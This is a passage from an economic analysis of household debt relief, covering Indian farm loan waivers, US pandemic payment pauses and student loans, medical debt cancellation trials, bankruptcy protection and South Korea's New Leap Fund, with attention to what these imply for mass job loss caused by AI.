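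A bank's main hold over a farmer is the risk that he will be refused another loan. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that Indian banks could seldom seize a farmer's land, because ownership records were poor, politicians intervened and enforcing a contract in court took almost four years on average. A waiver can weaken the bank's hold, since a farmer who kept his harvest money and then had his debt cancelled may not need the next loan. A farmer whose crop failed has no harvest money to keep, so he isn't tempted to withhold repayment in this way.

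The 2008 rules gave nothing to farmers who had paid on time. A farmer who saw his neighbor's name on the notice board could conclude that defaulting might be rewarded, and later events have mostly supported that conclusion. Thirteen states have carried out farm loan waivers since 2012, according to The Pioneer's *Distressed UP, Punjab, Maha farmers fail to benefit from farm loan waivers*. The article also reports a survey in which between 72 and 85 percent of farmers in three states agreed that waivers pushed honest farmers to default. These are opinions about other people, but a farmer deciding whether to repay would act on them.

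A farmer in Maharashtra could have seen four waivers in less than 20 years: the national one in 2008, a state one in 2017, another that covered up to Rs 200,000 per household, and a Rs 350 billion scheme in 2026. Rural Voice's *Farm Loan Waivers Return* reports that farmers had protested for the 2026 waiver and that similar demands followed in Karnataka and Gujarat. Bandyopadhyay's *How election promises of farm loan waivers hurt India's banking sector* describes party workers who kept a bank's debt collectors out of a whole region before the 2024 general election.

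Tamil Nadu tried a different rule in 2016, cancelling all loans that small farmers owed to cooperatives, whether or not they were overdue. Farmers therefore gained nothing by having fallen behind, though those who had repaid just before the cut-off date still got nothing. Raj and Prabu, who studied the scheme for the Reserve Bank, found that farmers just below the five-acre eligibility limit were at first less likely to get a new loan than those just above it. The gap narrowed as the cooperatives' funds returned to normal. The state was repaying the cooperatives over five years, which helped its budget but may have left them short of money to lend.

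Waghmare reported in *Farm debt waiver hits bank credit offtake, fans informal loan channels* that crop lending fell short of the banks' targets after the 2017 waivers in Uttar Pradesh and Maharashtra. This is weak evidence that the waivers reduced lending, because lending can miss a target for many reasons.

### When relief does not weaken repayment

Indarte and Kanz (2023), in *Debt Relief for Households in Developing Economies*, reviewed the research and built a simple model of the decision to default. In its last period, a household with income y and debt b defaults when:

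u(y) − σ ≥ u(y − b)

Here u is the satisfaction the household gets from what it can spend, and σ is its loss from defaulting, including shame and lost access to credit. Poorer households lose more satisfaction by paying, so they default first. An unexpected payment pause lowers σ once. Lenders have no reason to change their terms unless people expect another pause. In that case, more borrowers default, lenders charge more, and borrowers who always pay bear much of the cost.

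The model's result changes when taxpayers cover the write-off and everyone expects them to do so again, which gives lenders a reason to lend too freely. Indian banks did not lend too freely in the districts with the most relief, probably because the government had paid only for loans that were already bad.

Indarte and Kanz conclude that moral hazard depends mostly on whether relief changes what people expect. It is likely where politicians decide on relief case by case and can't credibly promise to stop, and less of a problem where fixed rules determine in advance who qualifies. In the United States, the number of people who file for bankruptcy depends only weakly on how much they would gain. Evidence on loans with built-in flexibility is mixed. Small borrowers who could skip two payments of their choice defaulted less often, while those whose first payments were delayed by two months invested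 more but defaulted more often.

In a survey of 1,630 Indian borrowers in two states that had recently forgiven debts, about 66 percent said relief would make them more likely to repay future loans, and 23 percent said less likely. But 59 percent said it made further relief more likely. Borrowers who want more loans may overstate their willingness to repay, so their answers about repayment deserve less weight than the defaults in bank records.

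### Lost harvests and lost jobs

The most useful Indian result for a country with sudden mass job loss is the difference between distressed farmers and the rest. Eligibility for the 2008 waiver depended on non-payment as a sign of need, which gave people a reason not to pay. A government could instead base relief on job loss, which employers and unemployment offices already record. Borrowers who still had jobs could not qualify by skipping payments, and few people would give up a salary to have a loan cancelled.

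The finding that distressed farmers repaid better is harder to apply to mass job loss. Like Babylonian farmers, they could earn again from the next harvest, but a worker whose occupation has disappeared would struggle to repay a new loan, even if willing.

AI might also eliminate jobs in waves, one occupation after another. Relief for the first group would then set a precedent for the next, much as one state's waiver has encouraged demands in others. Borrowers who expected to be laid off might take on larger debts while they still had wages to show a lender. Limiting relief to debts taken on before a past date would prevent this only for the first wave.

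Indarte (2022), in *The Costs and Benefits of Household Debt Relief*, treats debt relief as insurance against events such as job loss for people who have no other insurance. Relief therefore helps most where unemployment benefits are low or run out quickly. Rural India had little insurance and few unemployment benefits in 2008, and even there the farmers who gained from relief were mainly those who had suffered a loss.

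## Payment pauses and student loans in the United States since Covid-19

Unemployment in the United States rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to 14.8 percent in April, the highest rate since the Great Depression. Employers cut about 22 million jobs in two months. No other modern recession has come as close to sudden mass job loss, although about 78 percent of the unemployed in April were on temporary layoff and expected to go back. By December the unemployment rate had fallen to 6.7 percent.

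In response to the job losses caused by Covid-19, the US government raised unemployment benefits far above their usual level, sent cash to most households and let people pause payments on many of their debts, mainly through the CARES Act of March 27, 2020. None of these measures was a debt jubilee. President Biden tried to create one for student loans in 2022, but the Supreme Court blocked it.

### Permission to stop paying

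Under the CARES Act, borrowers with government-backed mortgages could pause their payments by asking and stating that the pandemic had caused them financial hardship. Servicers could not demand proof. Pauses could last a year, and later up to 18 months for some borrowers. The act also temporarily banned foreclosures on these homes, and federal agencies extended the ban until the summer of 2021.

The government automatically paused payments on the federal student loans it owned, cut their interest rate to zero and stopped collecting from people in default. Federal relief rules covered about two-thirds of mortgages and 90 percent of student loans, according to NBER's *Lessons from Pandemic-Related Debt Forbearance*. Congress made no such rules for car loans, credit cards or the remaining mortgages, but many lenders let those borrowers skip payments.

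Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021) used credit bureau records to follow a representative sample of more than 20 million Americans. They estimate that more than 70 million people had loans paused between March 2020 and May 2021 and skipped about $86 billion of payments. The average person with a paused mortgage skipped $4,254, compared with $398 for a paused car loan. Brookings' *Government and private household debt relief during COVID-19* (2021) summarizes the study.

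| Type of loan | Loans paused | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 6.3 million ($1.4 trillion) | The borrower if the government backed the loan, otherwise the lender |
| Student loans | 68 million ($655 billion) | The government, for the federal loans it owned |
| Car loans | 11 million | The lender |
| Credit cards and other revolving credit | 62 million | The lender |

Government rules accounted for about 80 percent of the relief. Lenders granted the rest voluntarily, since a lender can gain by waiting for payment from a borrower who is likely to find work again.

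### Who used the mortgage pauses

Fewer than 10 percent of homeowners eligible for a payment pause took one. Slides for the same study, by Matvos, Cherry and colleagues (2021), show that people with lower incomes and weaker credit scores were more likely to take one. Pauses were also more common in areas with more Covid-19 cases and greater economic decline. So requiring people to ask for relief directed it mostly to those who needed it, even though no one checked their answers. The automatic pause on student loans was much less well targeted to need.

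About 55 percent of the relief, in dollars, went to borrowers with above-median incomes, because they had larger loans. Some borrowers asked for a pause as a precaution and never used it. An earlier draft of *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* reported that a third of borrowers in a pause kept making full payments.

A homeowner's chance of getting a pause also depended on the servicer. Mortgage companies that take no deposits, often called shadow banks, serviced about half of the loans and granted fewer pauses than banks did, possibly in part because they worried about running out of cash. *The Financing of Debt Relief* (2026) describes the rules at Ginnie Mae, a government agency that guarantees securities made from pools of government-insured mortgages. The company that issues the securities has to pay investors on time even when homeowners don't pay, using its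 own funds while a delinquent loan stays in the pool. After three missed payments it may buy the loan out of the pool, but then it needs cash for the whole balance. Banks can fund both the payments and the buyouts from deposits.

At the peak in June 2020, 8.6 percent of US mortgages were in a pause. At that rate, a company servicing 10,000 mortgages with average payments of $1,500 would have to advance about $1.3 million a month. Servicers normally earned $400 to $1,000 a year per loan at the time of HAMP, so the company's entire monthly fee income would be at most about $830,000. Servicers eventually get their advances back if they stay in business until then. A pause for workers whose jobs never return would last longer and put more strain on these companies, unless the government lent them the money.

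### Why so few people defaulted

Delinquency usually rises with unemployment, but in 2020 it fell. Matvos and colleagues projected the earlier relationship forward and estimated that 1.5 to 2.5 million expected mortgage defaults did not happen. Payment pauses could explain this, and so could the extra income from the government.

To isolate the effect of pauses, researchers compared homeowners whose mortgages were just below and just above the maximum size that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy, which was $510,400 in most of the country in 2020. Those below the limit had a right to a pause, while those above it needed the lender's consent. Both groups could get the same unemployment benefits, and before the pandemic they had paused payments at nearly identical rates.

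During the pandemic, the pause rate was about 1.7 percentage points higher below the limit, and the share of missing defaults was about 0.7 points higher. That is one fewer default for every two or three pauses. Altogether, lenders paused about 5.4 percent of the loans near the limit. If every pause had the same effect, pauses reduced defaults by:

5.36 × (0.68 / 1.67) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The total shortfall in defaults near the limit was about 2.6 percentage points, so pauses would account for roughly 85 percent of it. That share probably overstates the effect of pauses nationwide, because people with mortgages of around half a million dollars are not typical borrowers. Lenders also did not report paused loans to credit bureaus as late, so the shortfall includes some homeowners who could not pay but had permission to skip payments.

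A pause prevents a default only if the borrower can resume payments afterward. *Mortgage Forbearance and Financial Distress in the Long Run* tests this using 500,000 credit reports and differences in how readily servicers granted pauses. It finds that pauses lowered mortgage delinquency by up to 5 percentage points and also reduced foreclosures, which makes it less likely that they merely hid defaults.

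### Unemployment benefits and cash payments

The CARES Act added $600 a week to every unemployment check until the end of July 2020 and extended benefits to self-employed and gig workers, who normally get none. Congress added $300 a week from January to early September 2021. It also sent most adults three payments, of $1,200, $600 and $1,400, with similar or smaller amounts for children. A couple with two children and a moderate income received $11,400 from the three payments, well over twice the amount that the average person with a paused mortgage skipped in mortgage payments.

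Someone who had earned $900 a week might normally get $450 in state benefits. The $600 weekly supplement raised this to $1,050, which was more than the lost wage. The same was true for most workers who qualified. This worker did not need to miss a mortgage payment. When the supplement ended, the worker was short $450 a week, or about $1,950 a month. Pausing a $1,499 mortgage payment would then have covered about three-quarters of the gap.

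Unemployment benefits and cash payments each came to more than $800 billion. Together they were at least 16 times the $100 billion of debt payments that Cherry and colleagues expected people to skip by the end of September 2021. Households as a whole therefore got much more help from the extra income than from skipping payments. The extra income also reached tenants and people without debts, and recipients did not have to pay it back.

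The extra income probably explains why people also kept up with debts that lenders paused less often. Delinquency on other kinds of loans fell modestly across the population during the pandemic, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). The effects of the extra income and the payment pauses are hard to separate precisely, because a worker with good benefits was less likely to need a pause and better able to end one.

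Unemployment benefits had problems that the pauses avoided. Old computer systems and huge numbers of claims delayed payments for weeks in many states, while homeowners could often get a pause through their servicer's website. Critics also argued that benefits higher than workers' previous wages discouraged them from returning to work, and about half the states ended the federal supplement before it was due to expire in 2021. A debt pause does not discourage work in this way unless it ends as soon as the borrower finds a job.

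### How the mortgage pauses ended

By May 2021 about 60 percent of borrowers with paused debts had left the pause, and most of them either had no missed payments to make up or made them up quickly. Most of those still in the pause had missed payments for many months. Matvos and colleagues estimated that homeowners still in a pause that September would owe an average of $14,200 in missed payments, or 3.4 months' income. Few could have paid that at once. Adding it to the loan balance would raise their payments by $90 to $120 a month.

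Most government-backed lenders offered easier terms, letting borrowers resume their old payment and moving the skipped amount to the end of the loan without interest. The skipped amount falls due when the owner sells, refinances or finishes paying. In the example from the first section, a family with a $1,499 payment that paused for a year would owe about $18,000 at the end of its 30-year mortgage. At 6 percent interest, $18,000 due in 30 years is worth about $3,000 today. Investors or the government agencies that insured the loans bore the difference, so a long interest-free deferral is partly a jubilee, though the benefit shrinks if the family sells or refinances early.

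The pauses ended in unusually good economic conditions. Unemployment fell below 4 percent by early 2022, and house prices rose by more than 30 percent in the two years after spring 2020. Owners who couldn't resume payments could usually sell for more than they owed. New York Fed economists called mortgage delinquency during the pandemic "artificially low" and judged that mortgages were still performing well by historical standards, according to KSL's news report on their data, *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025*. Displaced workers in a city that has lost its main industry might find neither new jobs nor buyers for their homes.

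### What student borrowers did with the money

The student loan pause allowed a cleaner test of what people do with relief, because it left out some borrowers by accident. Until 2010 the government ran two loan programs with the same terms. In one the Treasury made the loans, and in the other private banks made them with a government guarantee. Each college chose which program it used, so many students probably did not know who owned their loan. In 2020 the government could pause only the loans it owned. About 25 million people with government-owned loans in repayment stopped paying, while about 12 million with bank-owned federal loans got no pause.

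Dinerstein, Yannelis and Chen (2023), in *Debt Moratoria*, used credit records from the bureau TransUnion to compare about 300,000 borrowers whose student loans were paused with 355,000 whose loans were not. They included only people whose last student loan dated from 2010 or earlier, when both kinds of loan were still available. Monthly payments by borrowers with paused loans fell by $138 relative to those of the other group.

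These borrowers used the cash to take on more debt. Over the whole period, they owed an average of $1,200 more in mortgages, car loans and credit cards, or about 3 percent, and by its end they owed $1,800 more. By late 2021 they also owed about $1,500 more in student loans because they had stopped paying them down. Their total household debt was then about 5 percent higher than that of similar people who had kept paying.

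Dinerstein and colleagues found that the student loan payment pause did not reduce missed payments on other loans, which suggests that student loan payments had not been pushing many people into default on their credit cards or mortgages. Unemployment benefits and cash payments had probably already protected the people most at risk. The researchers note that their result may not hold in other periods.

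Easier access to credit doesn't seem to explain the new borrowing. The pause cleared old student loan defaults from people's records, which raised the credit scores of those with past delinquencies by 28 points, but they didn't borrow more. Nearly all the extra borrowing came from people who had never been delinquent, whose scores rose by only 2 points. The researchers suggest that many of them could already get a loan before the pause but lacked the cash for a down payment or the first few installments.

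The study infers spending from new loans, some of which people used to buy houses and cars that will last for years. It also covers people who had left college at least a decade earlier, most of whom kept their jobs. The result shows the problem with giving everyone the same pause. People with secure incomes used it to buy things on credit, and their larger debts would be harder to repay if they later lost their jobs.

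### The attempt to cancel student debt

In August 2022, with unemployment below 4 percent, President Biden announced a jubilee that would cancel $10,000 of federal student debt for people earning under $125,000, or $250,000 for a couple, and $20,000 for those who had received Pell Grants, the federal grants for poorer students. About 43 million people stood to benefit, at a cost of roughly $430 billion. Borrowers did not have to have lost a job to qualify.

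Dinerstein and colleagues found no change in borrowing after the announcement of the forgiveness plan, although the plan promised people a sum equal to 10 to 20 percent of the median American household's wealth. This fits the finding that homeowners in HAMP did not spend more when lenders forgave principal without lowering the payment. The student loan result is weaker evidence, since borrowers may have expected the courts to block the plan.

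The government relied on the HEROES Act of 2003, which lets the education secretary "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency so that borrowers don't end up worse off. Six states sued. Missouri could sue because a loan servicer it had created would have lost about $44 million a year in fees.

In June 2023, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the Biden administration's student loan cancellation plan in *Biden v. Nebraska*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the power to "modify" rules covers modest adjustments, and that the plan created a new program. He added that a measure this expensive needed clear authorization from Congress. Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the states had no right to sue and that the law did allow cancellation.

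The government had used the same law to extend the payment pause, and the court left that use alone. Congress passed a separate law that month that ended the pause and barred the administration from extending it again. After *Biden v. Nebraska*, a president can probably still pause federal student loans in a declared national emergency but needs Congress to cancel them on this scale. A jubilee for displaced workers would face the same obstacle if a government relied on old emergency powers. Roosevelt's cancellation of gold clauses avoided this problem because Congress had passed it.

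### Payments restart and defaults follow

Interest resumed in September 2023, and in October most borrowers owed their first payment in more than three years. Servicers did not report missed payments to credit bureaus until October 2024. A borrower defaults on a federal student loan after 270 days without payment, so new defaults began to appear on credit records only in late 2025.

According to the New York Fed, about one million people defaulted in the last quarter of 2025 and another 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. By the end of September 2026, 9.8 million people were in default, up from 5.2 million a year earlier. They owed $250.4 billion, about 15 percent of the student debt that the Education Department manages (Farrington 2026, *Student Loan Defaults Nearly Doubled In A Year*).

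The share of loans that are late but not necessarily in default has risen more slowly. At the end of 2025, 9.6 percent of student debt was at least 90 days late (New York Fed, *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit*, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026, the share was 10.9 percent (Derby, *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*, 2026). But the share of student debt becoming seriously late over a year fell from 14.26 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 7.72 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Farrington, *New York Fed*, 2026).

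Many of the recent defaults on federal student loans would probably have happened earlier without the payment pause. Nobody could newly default between March 2020 and late 2025. About a million federal borrowers a year defaulted before the pandemic, so the extra 4.6 million people in default by September 2026 are about as many as would have defaulted in four or five ordinary years. The New York Fed found that only about a quarter of recent defaulters had been behind on their loans in 2019. This is consistent with the explanation, because nearly half had no loan or no payment due then, and others would have fallen behind in any case.

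The long pause may also have made borrowers less likely to repay. Some had taken on new debts during it, and others may have waited for the promised cancellation, as Indian farmers waited for waivers. It isn't clear from the available figures how much each contributed.

Defaulting on a student loan makes it harder to get other credit. The average credit score of recent defaulters fell by 91 points, from 567 to 476, which will shut most of them out of ordinary loans while the default stays on their record, usually seven years. Many were also behind on other debts, including 56 percent of those with credit cards, nearly 40 percent of those with car loans and 20 percent of those with mortgages. However, the New York Fed expects little damage to lenders, since people who are delinquent or newly in default on student loans hold about 1 percent of mortgage debt.

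The government resumed some collections in May 2025 but in January 2026 delayed seizing wages and tax refunds. In March it agreed to move defaulted loans to the Treasury, which can hire private debt collectors (Blake, *Trump admin plans to hire student loan debt collectors*, 2026). The government can take up to 15 percent of a defaulter's pay. Seizures could begin in 2027 (News From The States, *Collections are coming for millions of student loans in default*, 2026). Like the wage deductions in Hungary, they would reduce what a laid-off worker gains from taking a new job.

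### The relief that remains

Although the Supreme Court blocked mass cancellation, the Biden administration cancelled more than $180 billion in student debt for about five million people through older programs between 2021 and early 2025. Most of this relief went to borrowers who had spent years in repayment, worked in public service, or been misled by their colleges. None of the programs was designed for sudden unemployment.

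Public Service Loan Forgiveness is the largest student loan forgiveness program still operating. It cancels what government and nonprofit employees still owe after ten years of payments. About 1.3 million people have benefited, but 500,000 forms are awaiting a decision and officials have closed 1.4 million as incomplete (Farrington, 2026, *1.4 Million PSLF Forms Were Closed As Incomplete*). HAMP had similar problems with paperwork.

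For someone who loses a job, student loan plans that tie the monthly payment to income are more useful than a one-time write-down because they can adjust to a long spell of unemployment. Under Income-Based Repayment, a borrower with no income owes nothing each month, and the government cancels any remaining debt after 20 or 25 years. The newer Repayment Assistance Plan, which opened in July 2026, has a minimum payment of $10 a month and cancels any remaining debt after 30 years. Interest can keep building up on some of these plans. Borrowers must also apply and report their current income, which many in financial trouble don't do.

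Biden's most generous income-driven repayment plan, SAVE, is closing. Republican-led states challenged it in court, and the Education Department announced its end in March 2026. *Student loan shake-up could impact millions of borrowers* (Blake, 2026) reports that as many as 5.5 million people were still waiting to leave it in November. *3 Major SAVE Plan Updates as Student Loan Borrowers Face New Challenges* (Minsky, 2026) reports that a court has since let the department continue moving them. The department plans to put those who don't choose a new plan on fixed payments that don't depend on income. The New York Fed thinks the largest wave of defaults has passed but warns of another rise when this group starts paying.

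Unemployed borrowers can postpone payments for up to three years through an unemployment deferment. In 2025 Congress abolished this option for loans made from July 2027 onward. Borrowers with those loans who lose their jobs will have to rely on income-based plans or a new emergency pause.

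## Cancelling the debts of people already in default

The US government keeps its defaulted student loans and can try to collect them indefinitely. But hospitals and banks often sell the unpaid debts owed to them, sometimes for less than a cent per dollar. A charity or government can therefore buy and cancel these debts cheaply, but the evidence on whether this helps the debtors is mixed.

### Why old debts sell for cents on the dollar

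A debt collector will pay roughly what it expects to recover from a debt, minus the cost of collecting. Suppose a hospital sells $1 million of unpaid bills. If the collector expects patients to pay $100,000 and plans to spend $45,000 on letters, calls and lawsuits, it can offer at most $55,000, or 5.5 cents on the dollar. The price falls as the debts age, because the people most able to pay have already done so. US states also limit the time a collector has to sue, which averages about six years.

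For *The Effects of Medical Debt Relief*, Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues (2024) worked with RIP Medical Debt (now Undue Medical Debt), a charity that buys and cancels medical debts. The charity paid 5.5 cents on the dollar for hospital bills a little over a year old and less than one cent for bills about seven years old. Between 2018 and 2022 it spent $35 million to cancel $8.48 billion of debt. By August 2024, 22 state and local governments had approved programs to cancel about $10.2 billion.

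But the low price also limits the benefit. If a patient would have paid only $50 of a $2,000 bill, cancelling it saves her $50. Relief can do much more than that only if it helps in other ways, such as ending calls from collectors, repairing her credit record, protecting her wages from seizure or making her less afraid to see a doctor.

### Two trials of medical debt relief

Kluender and colleagues tested these possibilities in two trials in which the charity bought the debts of randomly chosen people. In the trial of newer hospital bills, the charity cancelled $19 million for 14,377 people, an average of $1,321 each, while a collector pursued 61,496 others as usual. In the trial of older bills, it cancelled $150 million for 69,024 people, an average of $2,167 each, while 68,014 others still owed their debts.

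A year later, credit records showed no average benefit in either trial. People whose hospital bills the charity had cancelled were behind on an average of 0.01 fewer accounts than the comparison group, which averaged 1.2. Borrowing and bankruptcy were also unchanged.

The researchers surveyed 2,888 people from the hospital trial about 13 months after the debt relief. They found no improvement in physical health, access to care or ability to pay other bills. In the comparison group, 45 percent had at least moderate symptoms of depression. The rate was 3.2 percentage points higher among people who got relief, a difference that could be due to chance. The data rule out an improvement of more than 0.6 points, while the typical expert the researchers had consulted predicted 7 points.

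Experts probably expected too much because people with medical debt are much more likely to be depressed. Illness and low income can cause both debt and depression, and cancelling the debt does not remove either cause. Many recipients may also not have noticed the relief. Only about 24 percent of recipients surveyed said they had recently had medical debt forgiven, compared with 8 percent of the comparison group. The charity had sent recipients two letters and telephoned some of them, but the calls had no detectable effect on the results.

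Relief improved people's credit records for some of the older bills, which the collector was still reporting to credit bureaus as unpaid. Cancelling these debts raised credit scores by 3.4 points on average, and card limits later rose by $340, or 15 percent. Among people with no other debts in collection, scores rose by 13.8 points. Credit bureaus have since stopped listing many medical debts, so few people would get this benefit from a new program.

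The trials also found that people whose hospital bills the charity had cancelled were slightly less likely to pay their other bills, and 17.3 percent of them later had another bill sent to collectors, compared with 16.2 percent of the comparison group. They may have expected more relief, as Indian farmers did, or wrongly thought the charity had cancelled everything. Some people may also be comfortable with a certain amount of debt and feel less need to pay when they owe less.

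### Student loans with missing paperwork

Cancelling private student loans produced more encouraging results. A group of investment trusts called National Collegiate had bought many of these loans and sued borrowers who defaulted. To win, a trust had to document each sale of the loan from the original bank to itself, a record known as the chain of title. In thousands of cases the trusts couldn't, and the borrowers no longer had to pay.

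*Second Chance* (Di Maggio, Kalda and Yao, 2019) uses the discharge of debts with lost paperwork as a natural experiment, since the loss should have little to do with a borrower's prospects. After the discharge, borrowers reduced their total debts by 11 percent and had 24 percent fewer other accounts in arrears. They were more likely to move and to change jobs, and their incomes rose by about $3,000 over three years.

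The researchers attribute these gains to relief from debt overhang. A lawsuit can also make it risky for a borrower to be easy to find, and the discharge removed that risk. Luck alone may not have decided who got relief, because borrowers who fight a lawsuit may be more likely to expose missing paperwork than those who ignore it, and may also be more determined at work.

The federal student loan pause, by contrast, led people to borrow more because it freed cash they had been using for payments. National Collegiate's borrowers had already stopped paying, so the discharge gave them little extra cash each month.

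### Lower payments or less interest

The credit card experiment tested whether people in financial trouble need lower payments now or a smaller debt later. Money Management International, the largest nonprofit credit counseling agency in the United States, ran it with borrowers who were repaying their cards through a structured plan. The sample included 79,739 borrowers and 709 counselors, according to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials. *Targeted Debt Relief and the Origins of Financial Distress* (Dobbie and Song, 2020) matched the borrowers to tax, bankruptcy and credit records.

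Some borrowers, chosen at random, got better terms that combined lower monthly payments with interest write-downs. The lower payments helped immediately, while the write-downs helped only three to five years later, by ending the borrowers' plans sooner. The size of each concession varied between borrowers, which let Dobbie and Song separate the effects of the two.

Suppose someone owes $18,000 on credit cards at 10 percent interest and pays $400 a month:

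| Change to the plan | Monthly payment | Time to repay | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | 57 months | about $22,700 |
| Interest cut to 5 percent | $400 | 50 months | about $20,000 |
| Payment cut by $50 | $350 | 67 months | about $23,600 |

Interest write-downs significantly improved borrowers' finances and their results at work, but lower payments had no positive effect. This seems to contradict evidence from HAMP, where payment cuts reduced default and principal forgiveness did not.

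The contracts may explain much of the difference. HAMP's average payment cut was larger than many card borrowers' whole monthly payment, so it freed up much more cash. Stretching a card plan lowers the payment slightly but gives the borrower more months in which to lose a job or fall ill before finishing, which may cancel out the benefit. A card borrower can also expect to be free of debt within a few years, whereas most HAMP borrowers whose lenders cut their principal still owed more than their homes were worth and had decades of payments left.

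The borrowers in the experiment could still afford a repayment plan, which someone with no income could not, so the experiment doesn't show that cash is unimportant to people who lose their wages.

### What bankruptcy protection does for earnings

Under Chapter 13 of the US bankruptcy code, a debtor proposes to repay part of what he owes out of his income over three to five years. While the plan is in force, creditors generally have to stop suing him, seizing his wages and foreclosing on his home. If the judge dismisses the case, creditors can resume these actions.

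Courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges dismiss many more than others. In *Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes* (2015), Dobbie and Song used this to study 500,000 bankruptcy filings. For example, suppose a lenient judge grants protection to 60 of every 100 filers and a strict judge to 40. If the lenient judge's filers later earn $1,112 more a year on average, the 20 extra people with protection must account for the difference:

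$1,112 / 0.20 = $5,560 per person

Dobbie and Song estimated that bankruptcy protection raised filers' earnings by $5,562 a year. It also lowered their chance of foreclosure within five years by 19.1 percentage points and their chance of dying in that time by 1.2 points. These estimates apply to borderline cases, where the outcome depended on which judge was assigned.

Most of the difference arose because filers whose cases were dismissed did worse, not because protected filers did better. Someone who earned $25,000 before filing might still earn about that much with protection and less than $20,000 without it. The study therefore suggests that relief can prevent a financial crisis from damaging a person's earnings, but not that it can repair them years afterward. By measuring debtors' own earnings, it also adds to the evidence that generous bankruptcy rules protected local jobs in the Great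 Recession.

### Why some relief worked

The table compares these results with those for Danish court relief, which the section on Hungary described briefly.

| Relief | Situation before relief | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical bills (Kluender and colleagues) | Bills one to seven years old, few lawsuits, other debts left in place | No average benefit |
| Private student loans (Di Maggio and colleagues) | In default, with a lender willing to sue | Income about $3,000 higher over three years |
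| Credit card interest (Dobbie and Song) | Borrowers still repaying through a plan | Better finances and results at work |
| Chapter 13 (Dobbie and Song) | Creditors free to seize wages or foreclose | Earnings $5,562 a year higher than without protection |
| Danish courts (*The Long-Run Effects of Individual Debt Relief*) | Large debts that applicants could not repay | Earnings 26 percent higher, employment 11.7 points higher |

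The clearest difference is how much harm creditors could still do to the debtor. The medical debt collector wrote and called but sued only a small minority of people, usually those with large bills and property worth seizing. Many of the seven-year-old bills were probably too old to sue over. By contrast, National Collegiate was suing its borrowers, and Chapter 13 stops creditors who may be about to take a home.

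Wage seizure also matters, as it did for Hungarian borrowers in default. In Denmark, public creditors could take up to 20 percent of a debtor's income, and private creditors could have the debtor's valuable possessions sold. The committee that proposed the Danish law thought that debtors gave up looking for work because any improvement in their finances would go to creditors. That argument hardly applies to a $1,300 hospital bill that nobody will enforce.

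Medical relief was also too small to free people from debt. In the group with credit reporting, it removed $1,215 of an average $4,147 in medical debts with collectors, so most recipients still had collectors pursuing them. By contrast, Danish courts could cancel all of an applicant's unsecured debts, usually after the applicant had repaid a small part over five years. These payments were fixed in advance, so applicants who found better jobs could keep the extra pay.

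Timing may matter as much as the amount cancelled. The charity bought even the newer hospital bills at least a year after patients had fallen ill, lost income and fallen behind on payments. Kluender and colleagues think earlier relief is more promising, though their own trials did not test it. They point to another study in which hospitals gave patients financial help much sooner, and the patients then used more of the care they needed.

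Earlier relief costs more, however, because a recent debt is more likely to be repaid. A government that waits until a displaced worker's debts sell for a cent on the dollar can cancel them for almost nothing, but by then the worker may have lost his savings, home and good credit record. Under the Danish rules, courts normally refused relief to people whose unemployment seemed temporary, so a laid-off worker would first have had to show that he was unlikely ever to repay.

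### South Korea's New Leap Fund

South Korea is cancelling old debts on a national scale. President Lee Jae-myung promised relief during his 2025 election campaign, and in October 2025 the government launched the New Leap Fund, run by a state company, the Korea Asset Management Corporation. The fund buys unsecured personal debts of up to 50 million won (about $32,000) that have been overdue for at least seven years. At the launch, the Financial Services Commission's *A New Long-term Debt Restructuring Program Launched to Assist Vulnerable Groups* (2025) estimated that 1.134 million people owed 16.4 trillion won (roughly $10.6 billion) in such debts.

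Officials chose seven years because lenders can share default records for that long and a person must wait about as long before seeking another bankruptcy discharge. They based the 50 million won limit on the average debt of people who applied to a public debt counseling service, about 44.6 million won, according to *Gov’t to forgive personal debts under 50 million won*.

The fund buys the debts directly from lenders, without debtors having to apply, and collection stops at once. It cancels the debts of welfare recipients and other vulnerable groups without checking their finances, which comes close to a debt jubilee. Everyone else has to pass a means test.

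### Who pays and who refuses to sell

The government expected to spend 800 billion won on the purchases, half from the national budget and half from banks, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Radical Lee Jaemyung-Style Bad Bank... A Look at Previous Administrations*. That is about 5 percent of the face value of the eligible debts, similar to the price of the newer American hospital bills. Officials said the financial industry had agreed to contribute, but some bankers suggested they had little choice, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea’s debt aid for 1 million sparks debate over fairness*.

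Private moneylenders have been the main obstacle. They hold about 4.9 trillion won of eligible debts, 30 percent of the total. They object that a firm that paid 20 won for each 100 won of debt would lose 15 won by selling at 5, according to Asia Business Daily's *Loans Bought at 20% Can't Be Sold at 5%*. Regulators reply that the firms are asking too much because few of the debts are collectible. By the end of August 2026, the fund had bought 72 percent of the debts it was aiming for but only 16 percent of those held by moneylenders, according to Park (2026), in *New Leap Fund Relieves the Debts of 970,000 People*. The 15 institutions that had not joined were all moneylenders.

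A voluntary program is likely to miss the debts that trouble borrowers most, because lenders can keep the ones they expect to collect. Political pressure has helped in some cases. In May 2026 President Lee criticized Sangnoksu, a company set up during the credit card crisis of the early 2000s, for aggressively collecting debts more than 20 years old. The next month, Sangnoksu and similar firms agreed to sell about 1 trillion won of debts owed by some 108,000 people (Yu 2026, *110,000 debtors to escape collection pressure*).

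### The dispute over fairness

Many Koreans who struggled to repay similar loans get nothing from the fund. Economics professor Suk Byoung-hoon told JoongAng Sunday that the program could lead people to split their borrowing into small loans and hold out until the government cancels them. Because of the seven-year rule, nobody could qualify by defaulting after the announcement, so the risk is that people will expect another fund.

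President Lee rejects the charge of unfairness. He argues that other rich countries paid for the Covid-19 crisis with public money, whereas South Korea lent money to individuals and left them with the debt (Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*). The government also offered 500 billion won of low-interest loans over three years to people with equally old debts who had already agreed to a repayment plan. These loans partly compensate people who tried to pay, but they are worth much less than having the debt cancelled.

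### Progress in 2026

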